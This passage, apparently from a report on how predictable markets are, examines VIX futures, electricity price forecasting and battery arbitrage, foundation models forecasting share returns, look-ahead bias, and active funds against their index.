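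Traders can, however, buy VIX futures, which pay the difference between the VIX on a fixed date and a price agreed now. By Samuelson's theorem, the futures price should be near 32 and its changes should be unpredictable. Aragon, Mehra and Wahal (2018), in *Do Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly?*, tested this on every trading day from the start of VIX futures in 2004 to 2017. The VIX itself was very persistent, with a correlation of 0.98 from one day to the next. But neither its level nor its distance from its past average predicted the return on the futures over the next day, week or month, and the R² was always below 1%.

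They also tried the obvious trade of buying VIX futures when the index was more than one standard deviation below its average and selling them when it was more than one above. The trade lost 0.06% to 0.08% a day, which was not statistically different from zero. The result was the same for futures on the VSTOXX, a similar index based on 50 large eurozone companies.

With about 165 months of data, Aragon and colleagues can rule out a large amount of predictability in the futures but not a small amount. If the futures had been as predictable as changes in the VIX, with an R² of 19%, the t-statistic would have averaged over 5, and they could hardly have missed it. If the true R² had been 2%, the t-statistic would have averaged about 1.8, and they could easily have missed it.

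### What remains predictable in VIX futures

Hu and Jacobs looked for that small remainder with a sharper predictor. A high VIX on its own says little about the return on the futures, because the futures price already allows for the expected fall. They therefore compared the two directly:

expected return = (forecast of the VIX at expiry) / (futures price) − 1

If the forecast is 32.4 and the futures cost 34, the buyer should expect to lose 4.7%. In data from 2004 to 2022, this expected return explained 3.65% of the variance of the next month's return on the futures, with a t-statistic of about 3. It also explained 1.15% of the variance of the S&P 500's monthly return, because the VIX usually jumps when share prices fall.

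| Forecast for one month ahead | R² |
|---|---|
| Change in the VIX, from its level (implied by the simplest model) | about 19% |
| Return on VIX futures, from the expected return | 3.65% |
| Return on VIX futures, from the level of the VIX | below 1% |
| Return on the S&P 500, from the expected return on VIX futures | 1.15% |

A monthly R² of 3.65% is modest compared with the ceilings worked out earlier. Combined with the average return on the futures, it implies a yearly Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.8 before trading costs, so competition would not necessarily have removed this predictability.

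The remainder could be a risk premium. VIX futures in effect insure the buyer against a crash, and buyers of insurance should lose money on average. Buyers lost 3.7% a month over the whole period but gained 120% in September 2008 and 354% in March 2020. A trader who had sold $100 of futures a month before the March 2020 expiry would have lost $354. Hu and Jacobs also find that expected returns become more negative after volatility jumps, as they should if frightened investors pay more for protection. Unlike the variance risk premium, their predictor passes Eraker's test for a changing risk premium.

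Some of this evidence is fragile. When Hu and Jacobs reran the regression with less weight on turbulent months, the slope for one-month returns fell from 0.46 to almost zero, with a t-statistic of 0.3, so the short-run result depends on a few of those months. They also report an R² of 3.55% that they call out-of-sample, but it is the average R² of regressions they re-estimated every month and doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts were on new data. Hu and Jacobs acknowledge that another finding conflicts with the insurance explanation. Ing-Haw Cheng found in 2018 that the premium in VIX futures stays flat or even shrinks when risk rises, whereas an insurer would charge more.

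Van Tassel (2020), in *The Law of One Price in Equity Volatility Markets*, argues that part of the predictability comes from mispricing. His test compares VIX futures with S&P 500 options, so it doesn't need a model of the reward for risk. The options imply an upper limit for the futures price, because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. For example, if the VIX at expiry will be either 10 or 30 with equal probability, its average is 20. Traders can use options to buy the square of the VIX, which averages (100 + 900) / 2 = 500, and the square root of 500 is 22.4. If the futures cost more than 22.4, a trader can sell them, buy the options and make a profit whatever happens.

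Futures prices rose above this limit in 12% of Van Tassel's observations from 2007 to 2018, and on 31% of days for the contract closest to expiry. They fell below a lower limit in another 25%, although that limit depends on a model. The gap between the futures price and the upper limit predicted the following week's return on futures hedged with options, with an average R² of 6.7%, compared with the 1.6% ceiling worked out earlier for weekly forecasts.

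Trading costs explain much of why such a large R² can last. Van Tassel's strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3.0 before costs, but the hedge needed a whole portfolio of options. Hedging with stock-index futures, which is simpler but less exact, gave a ratio of 1.38 before costs and 0.62 after. Limits on who will trade probably matter too. Small investors buy products linked to the VIX, the banks that issue these products hedge by buying futures, and hedge funds mostly take the other side. When share prices fall, VIX futures rise less than the corresponding options, possibly because investors who bought protection sell it to take profits.

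The two explanations cover different parts of the evidence. A premium for bearing crash risk is the natural explanation for why buyers of VIX futures lose money on average, but it can't easily explain why two claims on nearly the same thing have different prices. Either way, trading has left VIX futures without most of the predictability that the VIX itself has.

A simple trading rule can easily appear to have found a pattern in prices when it is mostly collecting the premium. Aragon and colleagues tested a momentum rule that bought the futures if they had risen over the past three months and sold them if they had fallen. It earned 2.18% a month, but it was selling about 70% of the time, so it was mostly collecting the insurance premium. After an adjustment for the average return on the futures, it lost 0.39% a month, and after trading costs it lost 0.88%.

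### Electricity keeps its daily shape

Traders can buy electricity itself, unlike the VIX, but storing it is expensive. Where there is little solar power, electricity is cheap at night and expensive at noon. Where solar power is plentiful, it is cheap at midday and expensive in the early evening. These patterns repeat from day to day even though traders know about them.

A battery owner can profit from it by charging in the cheap hours and discharging in the expensive ones. But some energy is lost on the way, and every cycle wears the battery out. Trading can therefore close the price gap only until

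expensive price = cheap price / efficiency + wear per unit of energy

Suppose a battery returns 85% of the energy it takes in, costs €200,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of capacity and lasts for 6,000 cycles, so wear costs about €33 per MWh stored. If the low price is €40 per MWh, the high price must exceed about 40 / 0.85 + 33 = €80 per MWh before storing power is profitable. Electricity prices can therefore double predictably within a day without battery owners being able to gain from it.

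A share costs almost nothing to store. At an interest rate of 5% a year, holding a $100 share overnight costs 1.4 cents, so traders can remove nearly all of a predictable rise in its price. Storage costs limit how much of a predictable change in electricity prices traders can remove, as trading costs do for share returns, but the effect is far larger for electricity.

Electricity prices show that a volatile price can still be predictable. Weron and Misiorek (2005), in *Forecasting Spot Electricity Prices with Time Series Models*, put the volatility of spot electricity prices at up to 50% a day, over ten times that of natural gas or crude oil, which can be stored. Much of that movement comes from regular daily and weekly cycles, and much of the rest comes from spikes. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, list these cycles,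 sudden spikes and, in many markets, negative prices as the main features of the series. Prices become negative when wind and solar output exceeds demand and some producers would rather pay to keep running than shut down. A share price can't fall below zero, because an owner can abandon the shares.

### Price errors and load errors

In Europe, an auction at noon sets the price of electricity for every quarter-hour of the following day, so bidders have to predict 96 prices before it closes. The energy benchmark by Obermeier and colleagues offers the best public comparison between price and load forecasts because it applies the same model and error measure to both. Given weather and calendar data, and forecasting one to three days ahead, Chronos-2 had a median error of 31% of the usual level for prices and 4% for load. Without those inputs, the error for prices was 33%.

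The figure for prices combines German day-ahead prices, German prices for trading closer to delivery, the penalty prices that German suppliers pay for departing from their schedules, and prices in California. A tenth of the errors were below 11% and a tenth above 91%. Percentages also exaggerate errors when prices are near zero, as they often are on sunny days.

Skill allows a fairer comparison with share prices. Weron and Misiorek forecast Californian electricity prices for 2000, the year the state's power market collapsed. Their reference forecast repeated the price from the same hour of the previous day for Tuesdays to Fridays, and from the same hour and weekday of the previous week for other days.

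| Week in 2000 | Error of the reference forecast | Error of the model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 April | 5.0% | 3.0% | 39% |
| 10–16 April | 8.6% | 4.7% | 45% |
| 21–27 August | 18.2% | 13.9% | 24% |
| 13–19 November | 18.6% | 11.1% | 40% |

The model was a small regression on recent prices, forecast load and the day of the week. It clearly beat the reference even in the turbulent weeks, whereas a good daily forecast of a share price has close to zero skill. But the model's errors in August were more than four times as large as in early April. Even in 2005, Weron and Misiorek thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to forecast prices as accurately as load.

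Prices are harder to forecast than load partly because generators with higher costs start up as demand rises. An extra gigawatt (GW) of demand may add €2 to the price when there is plenty of spare capacity, but €50 when there is almost none. An error of 1 GW in the load forecast therefore matters little on most days, but can cause a large error in the price forecast when capacity is short. In the Californian data, prices rose steadily with load until mid-May 2000 and then began to jump in hours of high load.

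Wind and solar power make electricity prices harder to forecast, because the price depends mostly on how much the other power stations have to supply. Suppose a country uses 50 GW, and wind and solar provide 35 GW of it. If the demand forecast is typically off by 2% (1 GW) and the wind and solar forecast by 10% (3.5 GW), and the two errors are unrelated, the combined error is typically 3.6 GW. That is 24% of the 15 GW the other stations have to supply.

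Good weather data are therefore important. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) reports a live test in which every model forecasts the next day's prices, load, and wind and solar output for six European market zones, including France and Belgium. All models get the same data at 11:30 and must finish before the auction closes at noon. Over the first 32 days, in October and early November 2026, weather forecasts and other outside data cut the errors of ten foundation models by 37% to 51% across all four quantities.

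The strict deadline guards against a common form of look-ahead bias. European rules let grid operators publish their wind and solar forecasts as late as 18:00, six hours after the auction. Genov and colleagues point out that several studies of price forecasting used those forecasts as inputs, even though a bidder at noon couldn't have had them.

Weron and Misiorek's price forecasts for California generally didn't improve when they replaced the day-ahead load forecast with the load that actually occurred. The bidders hadn't known the actual load when they bid, so the price reflected their expectations.

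### Accuracy and profit

Someone who can forecast share returns can profit by buying or selling shares. To profit from a correct forecast that tomorrow's electricity will cost €40 a megawatt-hour at noon and €110 in the evening, they need a battery or a factory that can shift its production. The forecast doesn't lose its value as soon as others have it, because each owner of such equipment can move only as much power as its capacity allows.

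Lipiecki and Weron tested how much the accuracy of price forecasts matters to a battery owner. They compared nine versions of foundation models with two models designed for electricity prices, in Germany, Poland and Spain, from 2021 to 2025. Only the TabPFN models, which were trained on artificially generated tables of data, beat both specialized models in all three countries and on every measure of accuracy. Trading the battery on their forecasts also earned the most when the owner accepted more risk. For more cautious owners, forecasts from one of the specialized models, a neural network that predicts the whole distribution of prices, earned more.

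A more accurate price forecast can earn a battery owner less money, because the owner mainly needs to know which hours will be cheapest and which most expensive. A forecast that is €20 too high in every hour still leads to the right schedule, whereas one that is off by only €3 might put the evening peak in the wrong hour.

### What electricity futures should and shouldn't reveal

The level of electricity prices is much harder to forecast than their daily shape, because it depends on fuels that people do store and trade. When a gas-fired power station sets the price, its cost per MWh is roughly

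gas price / 0.52 + 0.37 × carbon price

according to the formula that Genov and colleagues use, in which 0.52 is the station's efficiency and 0.37 the tonnes of carbon dioxide it emits per MWh. With gas at €30 per MWh and carbon allowances at €75 a tonne, the cost is about €85. If gas rises by €10, electricity costs €19 more. Traders have already built any predictable rise in the gas price into gas futures. Both Genov and colleagues and Lipiecki and Weron accordingly give their models the latest closing price of fuel futures as an input, which amounts to a no-change forecast of fuel costs.

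Traders can also buy electricity futures, such as a contract in October for electricity delivered throughout January. The price should already reflect that January is cold and that people use more electricity in the evening. By Samuelson's theorem, apart from a risk premium, only news about things such as the weather, fuel prices and power-station breakdowns should then move it. The premium can be large and can go either way. A supplier that has promised households a fixed price may pay extra to lock in its costs in case prices spike, while a wind farm owner worried about low prices may accept less to lock in its income. For a commodity that can be stored cheaply, storage limits how far the futures price can rise above the spot price. Electricity is too expensive to store for this limit to apply, so, as with the VIX, the futures price depends on expectations and on who wants protection against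 price changes.

Testing this takes a long time. Ten years of monthly returns give 120 observations, enough for an even chance of detecting an R² of 3.3% but not an R² of 1%. Evidence from other futures is mixed. A 2012 study by Tobias Moskowitz, Yao Hua Ooi and Lasse Pedersen found that past returns predicted later ones in every commodity, bond, currency and share-index contract it examined. A later study traced the high profits from trading on this pattern to the way the strategy adjusted its bets for volatility. Without that adjustment, the strategy did about as well as holding the contracts. The apparent momentum in VIX futures also disappeared after an adjustment for the premium, so any trend in electricity futures would need the same check.

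### Batteries as traders

Batteries reduce the daily swing in electricity prices, much as traders reduce a predictable pattern in share prices. Charging when electricity is cheap raises the price in those hours, and discharging when it is expensive lowers the price. As batteries become cheaper, the swing should shrink, but only until the gap between high and low prices equals the cost of storage.

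Suppose each GW of extra demand or supply changes the price by €2, and that without batteries the price is €40 in the cheap hours and €110 in the expensive ones. With the costs assumed above, investors will keep adding batteries until they have about 6.8 GW. This ignores the slightly longer time a battery needs to charge than to discharge.

| Wear per MWh | Battery power | Cheap price | Expensive price | Gap |
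|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batteries | 0 | €40 | €110 | €70 |
| €33 | 6.8 GW | €54 | €96 | €43 |
| €17 | 10.6 GW | €61 | €89 | €27 |

Even if batteries cost half as much, more than a third of the gap would remain. Forecasters could still predict it, because building another battery to exploit it would lose money.

It's hard to tell from prices alone how much batteries have narrowed the gap, because solar power widens it. In the example, another 10 GW of solar output at midday would lower the cheap price by €20. Lipiecki and Weron show the share of renewable generation rising in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2017 to 2025, so a wider gap wouldn't prove that batteries have no effect, and a narrower one might come from a cloudy year. A better test would compare days with similar load, wind and sunshine before and after many batteries arrived. The daily price cycle is still large enough for Lipiecki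 and Weron to use battery trading as a test of forecasts.

Large numbers of batteries would also make electricity prices respond to forecasts, which has mostly not happened so far. If every owner uses a similar model and charges in the hour forecast to be cheapest, the added demand raises the price and that hour is no longer the cheapest. Forecasters would then have to predict what the other batteries will do, as well as the weather and the evening peak.

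## How forecasting models perform on past share returns

Time-series foundation models forecast a country's electricity load better than standard methods trained on that load alone. Share returns are harder to forecast because competition among traders leaves few patterns for a model to learn. When researchers tested these models on past returns, the results depended heavily on the error measure, trading costs and the dates of the training data.

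### What a pretrained model brings to share returns

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to forecast what follows stretches of many different series. Amazon's Chronos divides each past value by the average absolute size of the values in the history, sorts the results into a fixed set of bins, and predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. Google's TimesFM cuts the history into blocks of 32 values and predicts the numbers directly. *Comparing Classical and Foundation Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Kourntidis, 2026) reports that TimesFM was trained mainly on Google search trends and Wikipedia page views, and Chronos on public datasets from many fields. Such series have daily or weekly cycles and trends that last for a while, so continuing those patterns usually works well.

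With share returns, continuing a recent trend is costly. If a model's forecasts are unrelated to the returns and the reference is a forecast of zero, then

out-of-sample R² = − Var(forecast) / Var(return)

Forecasting tomorrow's return as the average of the last five daily returns gives an R² of about −20%, and using the last 21 gives about −5%.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, collected daily excess returns from 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023. Their main test covers about 3,100 US shares a day from 2001 to 2023. Each model forecasts a share's next daily return from the share's last 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns. The conclusions in the November 2026 revision are more cautious than those in the original from a year earlier.

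The largest version of Chronos, used zero-shot, had an out-of-sample R² of −47% with 5 past returns as input, −24% with 21, −2.5% with 252 and −1.4% with 512. By the formula above, an R² of −47% means the forecasts were about two-thirds as large as the returns. For a share that typically moves 3% a day, Chronos was forecasting moves of about 2%. If such a share's true R² is 0.1%, the predictable part of its return is typically about 0.1%.

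The main benchmark was CatBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The table also shows Chronos after further training (fine-tuning) on US returns, and a smaller Chronos that Rahimikia and colleagues trained from scratch on US returns alone. The Sharpe ratios are for a trading strategy described below, before costs.

| Model | R², 5 past returns | R², 512 past returns | Direction right, 512 | Sharpe ratio, 5 | Sharpe ratio, 512 |
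|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | 51.2% | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −46.9% | −1.4% | 51.0% | −4.0 | 2.9 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −17.0% | −1.9% | 50.3% | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Chronos, US returns only | −3.2% | −0.6% | 51.4% | −0.1 | 5.4 |

No model in the table forecast the size of returns better than always predicting zero. Fine-tuning reduced the squared errors when the input was short, but the resulting forecasts were useless for choosing shares.

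### How 51% accuracy becomes a Sharpe ratio of 6

CatBoost's forecasts were right about the direction 51% of the time, yet a strategy that traded on them had a Sharpe ratio of about 6 before trading costs, compared with 0.4 for the market. The profit came from ranking thousands of shares. Every day the strategy bought the tenth with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, with an equal amount of money in each share.

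Suppose each share has a daily volatility of 3%, and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.035 with the returns. That is an R² of 0.12%, and it gives the right direction 51.1% of the time. If forecasts follow a normal distribution, the top tenth lie on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so these shares beat the average share by

0.035 × 1.75 × 3% = 0.18% a day

The bottom tenth fall short by the same amount. With half of the positions on each side, the strategy earns 0.18% a day, very close to the 0.186% that CatBoost earned with 512 past returns.

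Trading on this forecast for a single share would give a yearly Sharpe ratio of only 0.035 × √252, or 0.56. Trading about 600 shares cancels out most of the company-specific noise. If the noise in different shares were unrelated, the strategy's volatility would be about 0.12% a day and its Sharpe ratio about 24. CatBoost's actual volatility was 0.46% a day, which gives the Sharpe ratio of 6.4. The volatility was higher because the shares it bought and the shares it sold also differed in traits common to many companies, such as their industry.

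A model with the same signal can have a negative R², because R² also penalizes errors that don't affect the ranking of the shares. If returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the model's forecast for every share on some day is 0.1 percentage points too high, this adds 0.1²/3², or 0.11%, of the variance to the mean squared error. R² falls from 0.12% to about 0.01%, but the ranking stays the same.

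The two measures can diverge much further. Toto, an earlier version of the model that had the lowest error on electricity load, had a gross Sharpe ratio of 6.1 with 512 past returns and an R² of −111%. Its forecasts were far too large but put the shares in a useful order. Rahimikia and colleagues tried more than a dozen pretrained models, including Toto, and none did consistently well across input lengths and measures. In another test, quadrupling the length of TimesFM's input blocks raised the R² by 45 percentage points but lowered the Sharpe ratio by 3.7.

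Chronos had a ratio of −4.0 with five past returns. It expected recent moves to continue, while daily returns of individual shares tend to reverse slightly. Betting against Chronos would have been very profitable before costs, but a trader would have had to know to do so in advance.

### Profits that trading costs remove

Almost all of the gross profit came from small companies. When CatBoost ranked only the smallest quarter of companies, the strategy earned 126% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 12.7. It earned 1.4% a year, with a ratio of 0.16, when CatBoost ranked only the largest quarter.

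Part of the small-company profit probably never existed, because traders couldn't always have bought at the recorded price. Suppose a small company's shares are worth $10 all week, and traders can buy at $10.03 and sell at $9.97. If Monday's last trade is a sale, the recorded price is $9.97. Tuesday's last trade is equally likely to be a sale or a purchase, so Tuesday's recorded price will average $10, and a model that forecasts a rise of 0.3% will be right on average. But a trader who acts on this forecast buys at $10.03, sells at $9.97 and loses 0.6%.

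Rahimikia and colleagues don't test this explanation, but other evidence fits it. They cite a 2012 study in which Nagel found a gross Sharpe ratio of 8.4 for a simple strategy that bet on daily reversals in recorded prices, so a ratio of 6 doesn't require a sophisticated model. In Germany, CatBoost's R² for daily returns was 6.3%, about 19 times the ceiling calculated earlier. It seems more likely that the recorded prices were misleading than that German traders overlooked such a large pattern for 23 years.

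To test the effect of trading costs, Rahimikia and colleagues subtracted 0.20% or 0.40% a day from the models' profits. CatBoost made only 0.186% a day before costs, so the 0.20% charge exceeded its profit and reduced its Sharpe ratio from 6.4 to −0.5. At 0.40%, every model for which they reported costs had a negative ratio, and CatBoost's was −7.3. In a third test, they charged 0.11% a day for large companies and 0.21% for small ones. The best ratio was 0.7, and CatBoost's was 0.2.

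These charges are only a rough guide because they apply to every position every day, even to shares the strategy keeps. If the strategy replaced all its shares daily, a charge of 0.20% would mean 0.10% for each purchase or sale, which is modest for small companies. If it kept half of them each day, the charge would mean 0.20% per trade. The calculation also omits the fee for borrowing shares to sell short, which tends to be highest for small companies. A strategy that weighed each forecast against the cost of acting on it would trade less and might keep more of the profit, but Rahimikia and colleagues didn't test one.

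### Training on financial data only

Chronos did much better when it learned from returns alone. With 512 past returns, the version that Rahimikia and colleagues trained from scratch had a gross Sharpe ratio of 5.4, compared with 2.9 for the version they used zero-shot. The first has about 46 million parameters and the second 710 million. Among the largest companies, the version trained from scratch had a ratio of 0.8, while CatBoost's was close to zero. The researchers retrained it for every test year on data up to the end of the previous year. All the experiments with foundation models took about 50,000 hours on graphics processors.

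More data helped some foundation models but not CatBoost. Training CatBoost on worldwide returns instead of only US returns lowered its Sharpe ratio from 6.4 to 4.7. A small TimesFM had a ratio of 3.6 after training on US returns and 7.6 after training on worldwide returns and up to 153 characteristics of each company, such as its profitability. But replacing the company data with an equal amount of artificial data, made by randomly combining waves, trends and noise, worked almost as well (7.1).

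The gain therefore can't have come mainly from financial knowledge in the company data. A plausible explanation is that the varied series shrank the forecasts toward zero. TimesFM's R² rose from −15% to between −1% and −2% with either kind of extra data, which suggests that its forecasts became much smaller.

The Sharpe ratios of all the models fell toward the end of the period, despite more training data. McLean and Pontiff found a similar decline in published trading strategies.

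### Eight wins out of ten

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, ask whether someone who has only one share's price history should use a pretrained model or train a new one. They forecast the daily returns of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan and Meta over the next 20 trading days, from ten start dates between August 2024 and February 2026. They compare six pretrained models, used without further training, with five neural networks, each trained on the returns of a single share. Every model receives the last 512 returns as input.

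The ten tasks cover five shares, each tested once with ordinary returns and once with logarithmic returns, which are almost the same for daily moves (a 3% rise becomes 2.96%). Pretrained models had the lowest error in eight tasks, which amounts to four of the five shares. A neural network had the lowest error on Meta.

In six of the ten tasks, even the best model had a larger error than a forecast of zero return, which is the same as predicting no change in price. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin found a statistically significant gain over that forecast in only two cases, Chronos on Amazon and Salesforce's Moirai-2.0 on Alphabet, both with a p-value of 0.042. Their table contains ten such tests, and a simple correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below 0.005, which neither result meets.

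The significant gains are also suspiciously large. Moirai-2.0 reduced the average error on Alphabet by 23%. If returns follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to an R² of about 40%, more than a hundred times the ceiling for daily returns. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Dividing a model's error by one minus its skill should give the error of the no-change forecast, which must be the same for every model tested on the same days. For Apple, this gives 0.0101 for TimesFM and about 0.0121 for the others. The models may therefore have forecast different days, and some of the gains may have come from testing on calmer days.

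The study also compares the models with a very weak reference, a forecast that repeats the return from five days earlier. A forecast of zero misses by the size of the new return, but repeating an old return adds that return's noise, so the typical error is √2 times larger. In Kourntidis's tests on hourly Microsoft returns, repeating the last return had an error of 0.0084, which is 1.4 times the error of about 0.0060 for the other models, which forecast almost zero. A forecast of zero should therefore score about 0.71 against this reference, with lower scores better. The best scores for JPMorgan (0.77) and Meta (0.81) are worse than that, even though any score below 1 looks like skill.

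Kourntidis also forecast Microsoft's share price. No foundation model beat the no-change forecast one or five days ahead. An automatic procedure for choosing among ARIMA models, a family of classical statistical models, often selected the no-change forecast. For forecasts 63 trading days ahead, Chronos had an average error of 5.7%, compared with 7.2% for no-change. But the test period began in January 2023, and Microsoft's share price rose by more than half that year. A model that tends to continue a rise will beat the no-change forecast in such a period, whether or not it has any lasting skill.

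### The Exchange-Rate dataset

General forecasting benchmarks contain few financial series. A common one is the Exchange-Rate dataset, which has the daily values of eight currencies from 1990 to 2016. Researchers usually give a model the recent values and have it forecast the next 96 to 720 days.

In 2022 Ailing Zeng and colleagues compared several elaborate neural networks on this dataset with a forecast that repeats the last value. Repeating the last value beat all the Transformer models, the type of network behind most language models. For 96-day forecasts, its squared error was about 45% lower than the best Transformer's.

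A random walk explains why. If each day's change has variance σ², the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of hσ² after h days. Suppose a model instead extends the average daily change of the last L days. That average is pure noise, with variance σ²/L, and after h days the model has multiplied it by h. Its expected squared error is

hσ² + h²σ²/L = hσ² × (1 + h/L)

With 96 past days and a forecast of 96 days, the error on the last day is twice that of the no-change forecast, and the average error over all 96 days is 67% larger. A flexible network can learn to imitate the no-change forecast, but it can't do better on a true random walk.

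Other kinds of models have the same difficulty as neural networks. According to *Prediction in Projection* (2018), sophisticated economic models of currencies have also failed to consistently beat a forecast that repeats the last value.

*Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory* (2025) reports a more favorable result for the currencies of Brazil, Russia, India and China. Deep neural networks did worse than classical statistical methods, probably because there was little training data. A new hybrid of the two, which also used other economic series, did best at most horizons. The hybrid's designers ran the comparison themselves on a small sample, so independent tests on later data would be more convincing.

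The Exchange-Rate dataset is also too small to rank good models. The test usually covers the last fifth of the data, about 1,500 days, which is enough for only two separate 720-day forecasts per currency. The currencies also tend to move together against the US dollar, so a few swings in the dollar can determine the ranking.

Critics recommend always reporting the no-change forecast, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) argues that nobody can judge a complex model without it. Comparing a model with this forecast also helps show whether its price forecasts look accurate only because prices usually change little from one period to the next. Newer benchmarks reduce the influence of any one dataset by averaging over many. In one of these, GIFT-Eval, three zero-shot foundation models had lower errors than all the statistical and neural methods that *From Vector Autoregressions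 to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists.

Forecasting benchmarks still contain little financial data. Kourntidis notes that the widely used Monash archive consists mostly of energy, transport and retail data. A high rank on such benchmarks is good evidence that a model can continue cycles and trends, but little evidence that it can forecast share returns. Rahimikia and colleagues therefore warn investors against relying on leaderboards.

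### Look-ahead bias in pretrained models

A forecasting model's training data can leak future information into a backtest even if every input predates the forecast, as can happen with language models given old headlines. If the training data run through 2015, a forecast for January 2010 may reflect later events. The leak can also come from related series. A model that was never trained on Microsoft's share price may have been trained on hundreds of other series that include the crash of March 2020.

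Kourntidis couldn't rule out this problem for Chronos, TimesFM or a third model, Sundial, because the published descriptions of their training data don't list every series. The 2022 downturn was the least likely of the study's three market disruptions to be affected, since it came after the published end dates of the models' training data. The no-change forecast beat all three models in that test.

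Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, measured the effect of training on future data. They used five sets of models released by Rahimikia, Ni and Wang. Each set has a separate model for every year, trained only on data up to the end of that year. They gave models from different years the same past returns and used each model to forecast the same excess return on a country's stock market over the next one to twelve months.

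Training on data from after the forecast date mostly made the forecasts worse. Among models trained on US shares, it led to larger squared errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. These combinations overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 separate experiments. Adding a year of training data from before the forecast reduced the error by 0.7 points, measured as a percentage of the error from forecasting the historical average. Adding the next year, which included the period being forecast, increased it by 5.7 points.

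To see how this can happen, let e be the original model's error (the return minus its forecast) and d the change in the forecast when a later model replaces it. The squared error falls on average by

2 E[e·d] − E[d²]

The later model therefore improves the forecast only if its changes are correlated strongly enough with the original errors to make up for the size of the changes. If monthly returns have a volatility of 4.6% and the forecasts typically change by 1 percentage point, that correlation must exceed 1/(2 × 4.6), or 0.11. A model that had memorised the actual returns would easily reach this. The models trained on US shares usually didn't, so their extra data changed the forecasts without making them more accurate.

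The direction of the bias depends on the training data. For models trained on shares worldwide, future data improved the typical US forecast by 1.4 points. In the main test, trading on the forecasts of the later US-trained models instead of the properly dated ones typically lowered risk-adjusted returns by 1.8 percentage points a year.

Language models seem more prone than forecasting models to benefit from future data. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve language models with yearly training cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and tests them on 61,000 sets of company news headlines. Models whose training data covered the outcome had a significant advantage in predicting returns, of 0.26 percentage points per standard deviation of their signal. Language models are probably more prone to this because a headline names the company and the event, so the model can recall what happened next, while a forecasting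 model is given only a sequence of numbers, which is much harder to recognize.

Tests of forecasting models involve some hindsight even when the models are trained only on data from before each forecast. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the smallest Chronos model, trained this way, forecast monthly US returns with a squared error 3.45% lower than that of the historical average. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, this implies a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, which is high but not impossible. But Amazon published Chronos only in 2024, so no investor could have used it for most of the test period.

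A test that uses only returns from after a model's release avoids both problems but takes a long time. The best Sharpe ratio that Rahimikia and colleagues found after costs was 0.7. A strategy with that ratio takes about eight years of trading to reach a t-statistic of 2, even if the pattern doesn't weaken in the meantime.

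## How funds, contestants and AI agents perform in live markets

A live test rules out look-ahead bias because the forecast comes before the outcome. The trader also pays real costs and can buy only at prices a seller will accept. But a year of live trading produces only a year of returns, which is mostly noise.

### How long a live record has to be

Since a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T, a true ratio of S reaches a t-statistic of 2, on average, after

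T = 4 / S²

For a ratio of 0.5, that is 16 years for an even chance of passing the test. An 80% chance takes about 31 years.

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Record needed for an even chance | Record needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 years | 196 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 31 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 6 | 6 weeks | 11 weeks |

The same formula works for a fund's average gain over its index, divided by the volatility of that gain. A manager who beats the index by an average of 1% a year, with a volatility of 5%, has a ratio of 0.2 and would need a century to prove that the gain wasn't luck.

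Live trading exposes exaggerated claims much faster. If a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 4 in a backtest and zero in its first live year, the gap is four standard errors.

### Active funds against their index

An active fund buys the shares its manager expects to do well, while an index fund holds the shares in an index. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, regularly compares the two. The company earns money from index funds, but its method is simple. Edwards explains in *SPIVA By the Numbers* that it lists all the active funds on sale at the start of a period, then counts how many survived and beat the index, treating the rest as losers.

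*SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) gives the latest figures, which cover the first half of 2026. The table's figures for the longest periods come from *The Data on Active Large Cap Underperformance* (2025), whose data end a year earlier.

| Period | US large-cap funds behind the S&P 500 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 67% | Ganti and colleagues |
| 1 year to end of 2025 | 79% | Edwards |
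| 5 years to end of 2025 | 89% | Edwards |
| 10 years to end of 2024 | 84% | *The Data on Active Large Cap Underperformance* |
| 15 years to end of 2024 | 89.5% | *The Data on Active Large Cap Underperformance* |

Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, counts only three years out of 25 in which most large-cap funds beat the index.

These figures don't show that managers forecast worse than chance. Suppose every fund matches the index on average before costs, charges 1% a year, and has yearly returns that vary around the index with a standard deviation of 5%. The share of funds behind the index after T years is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.2√T, which is 58% after one year and 78% after fifteen. Total costs grow in proportion to time, but the typical gap due to luck grows only with its square root, so the share behind rises over longer periods even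 if skill never changes.

Closures raise it further. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports that 47% of US domestic share funds survived the 20 years to 2025, while IFA's *Active Fund Managers vs. Indexes* reports that nearly 64% closed or merged. The two figures can't both be right, but both imply that more than half of the funds disappeared.

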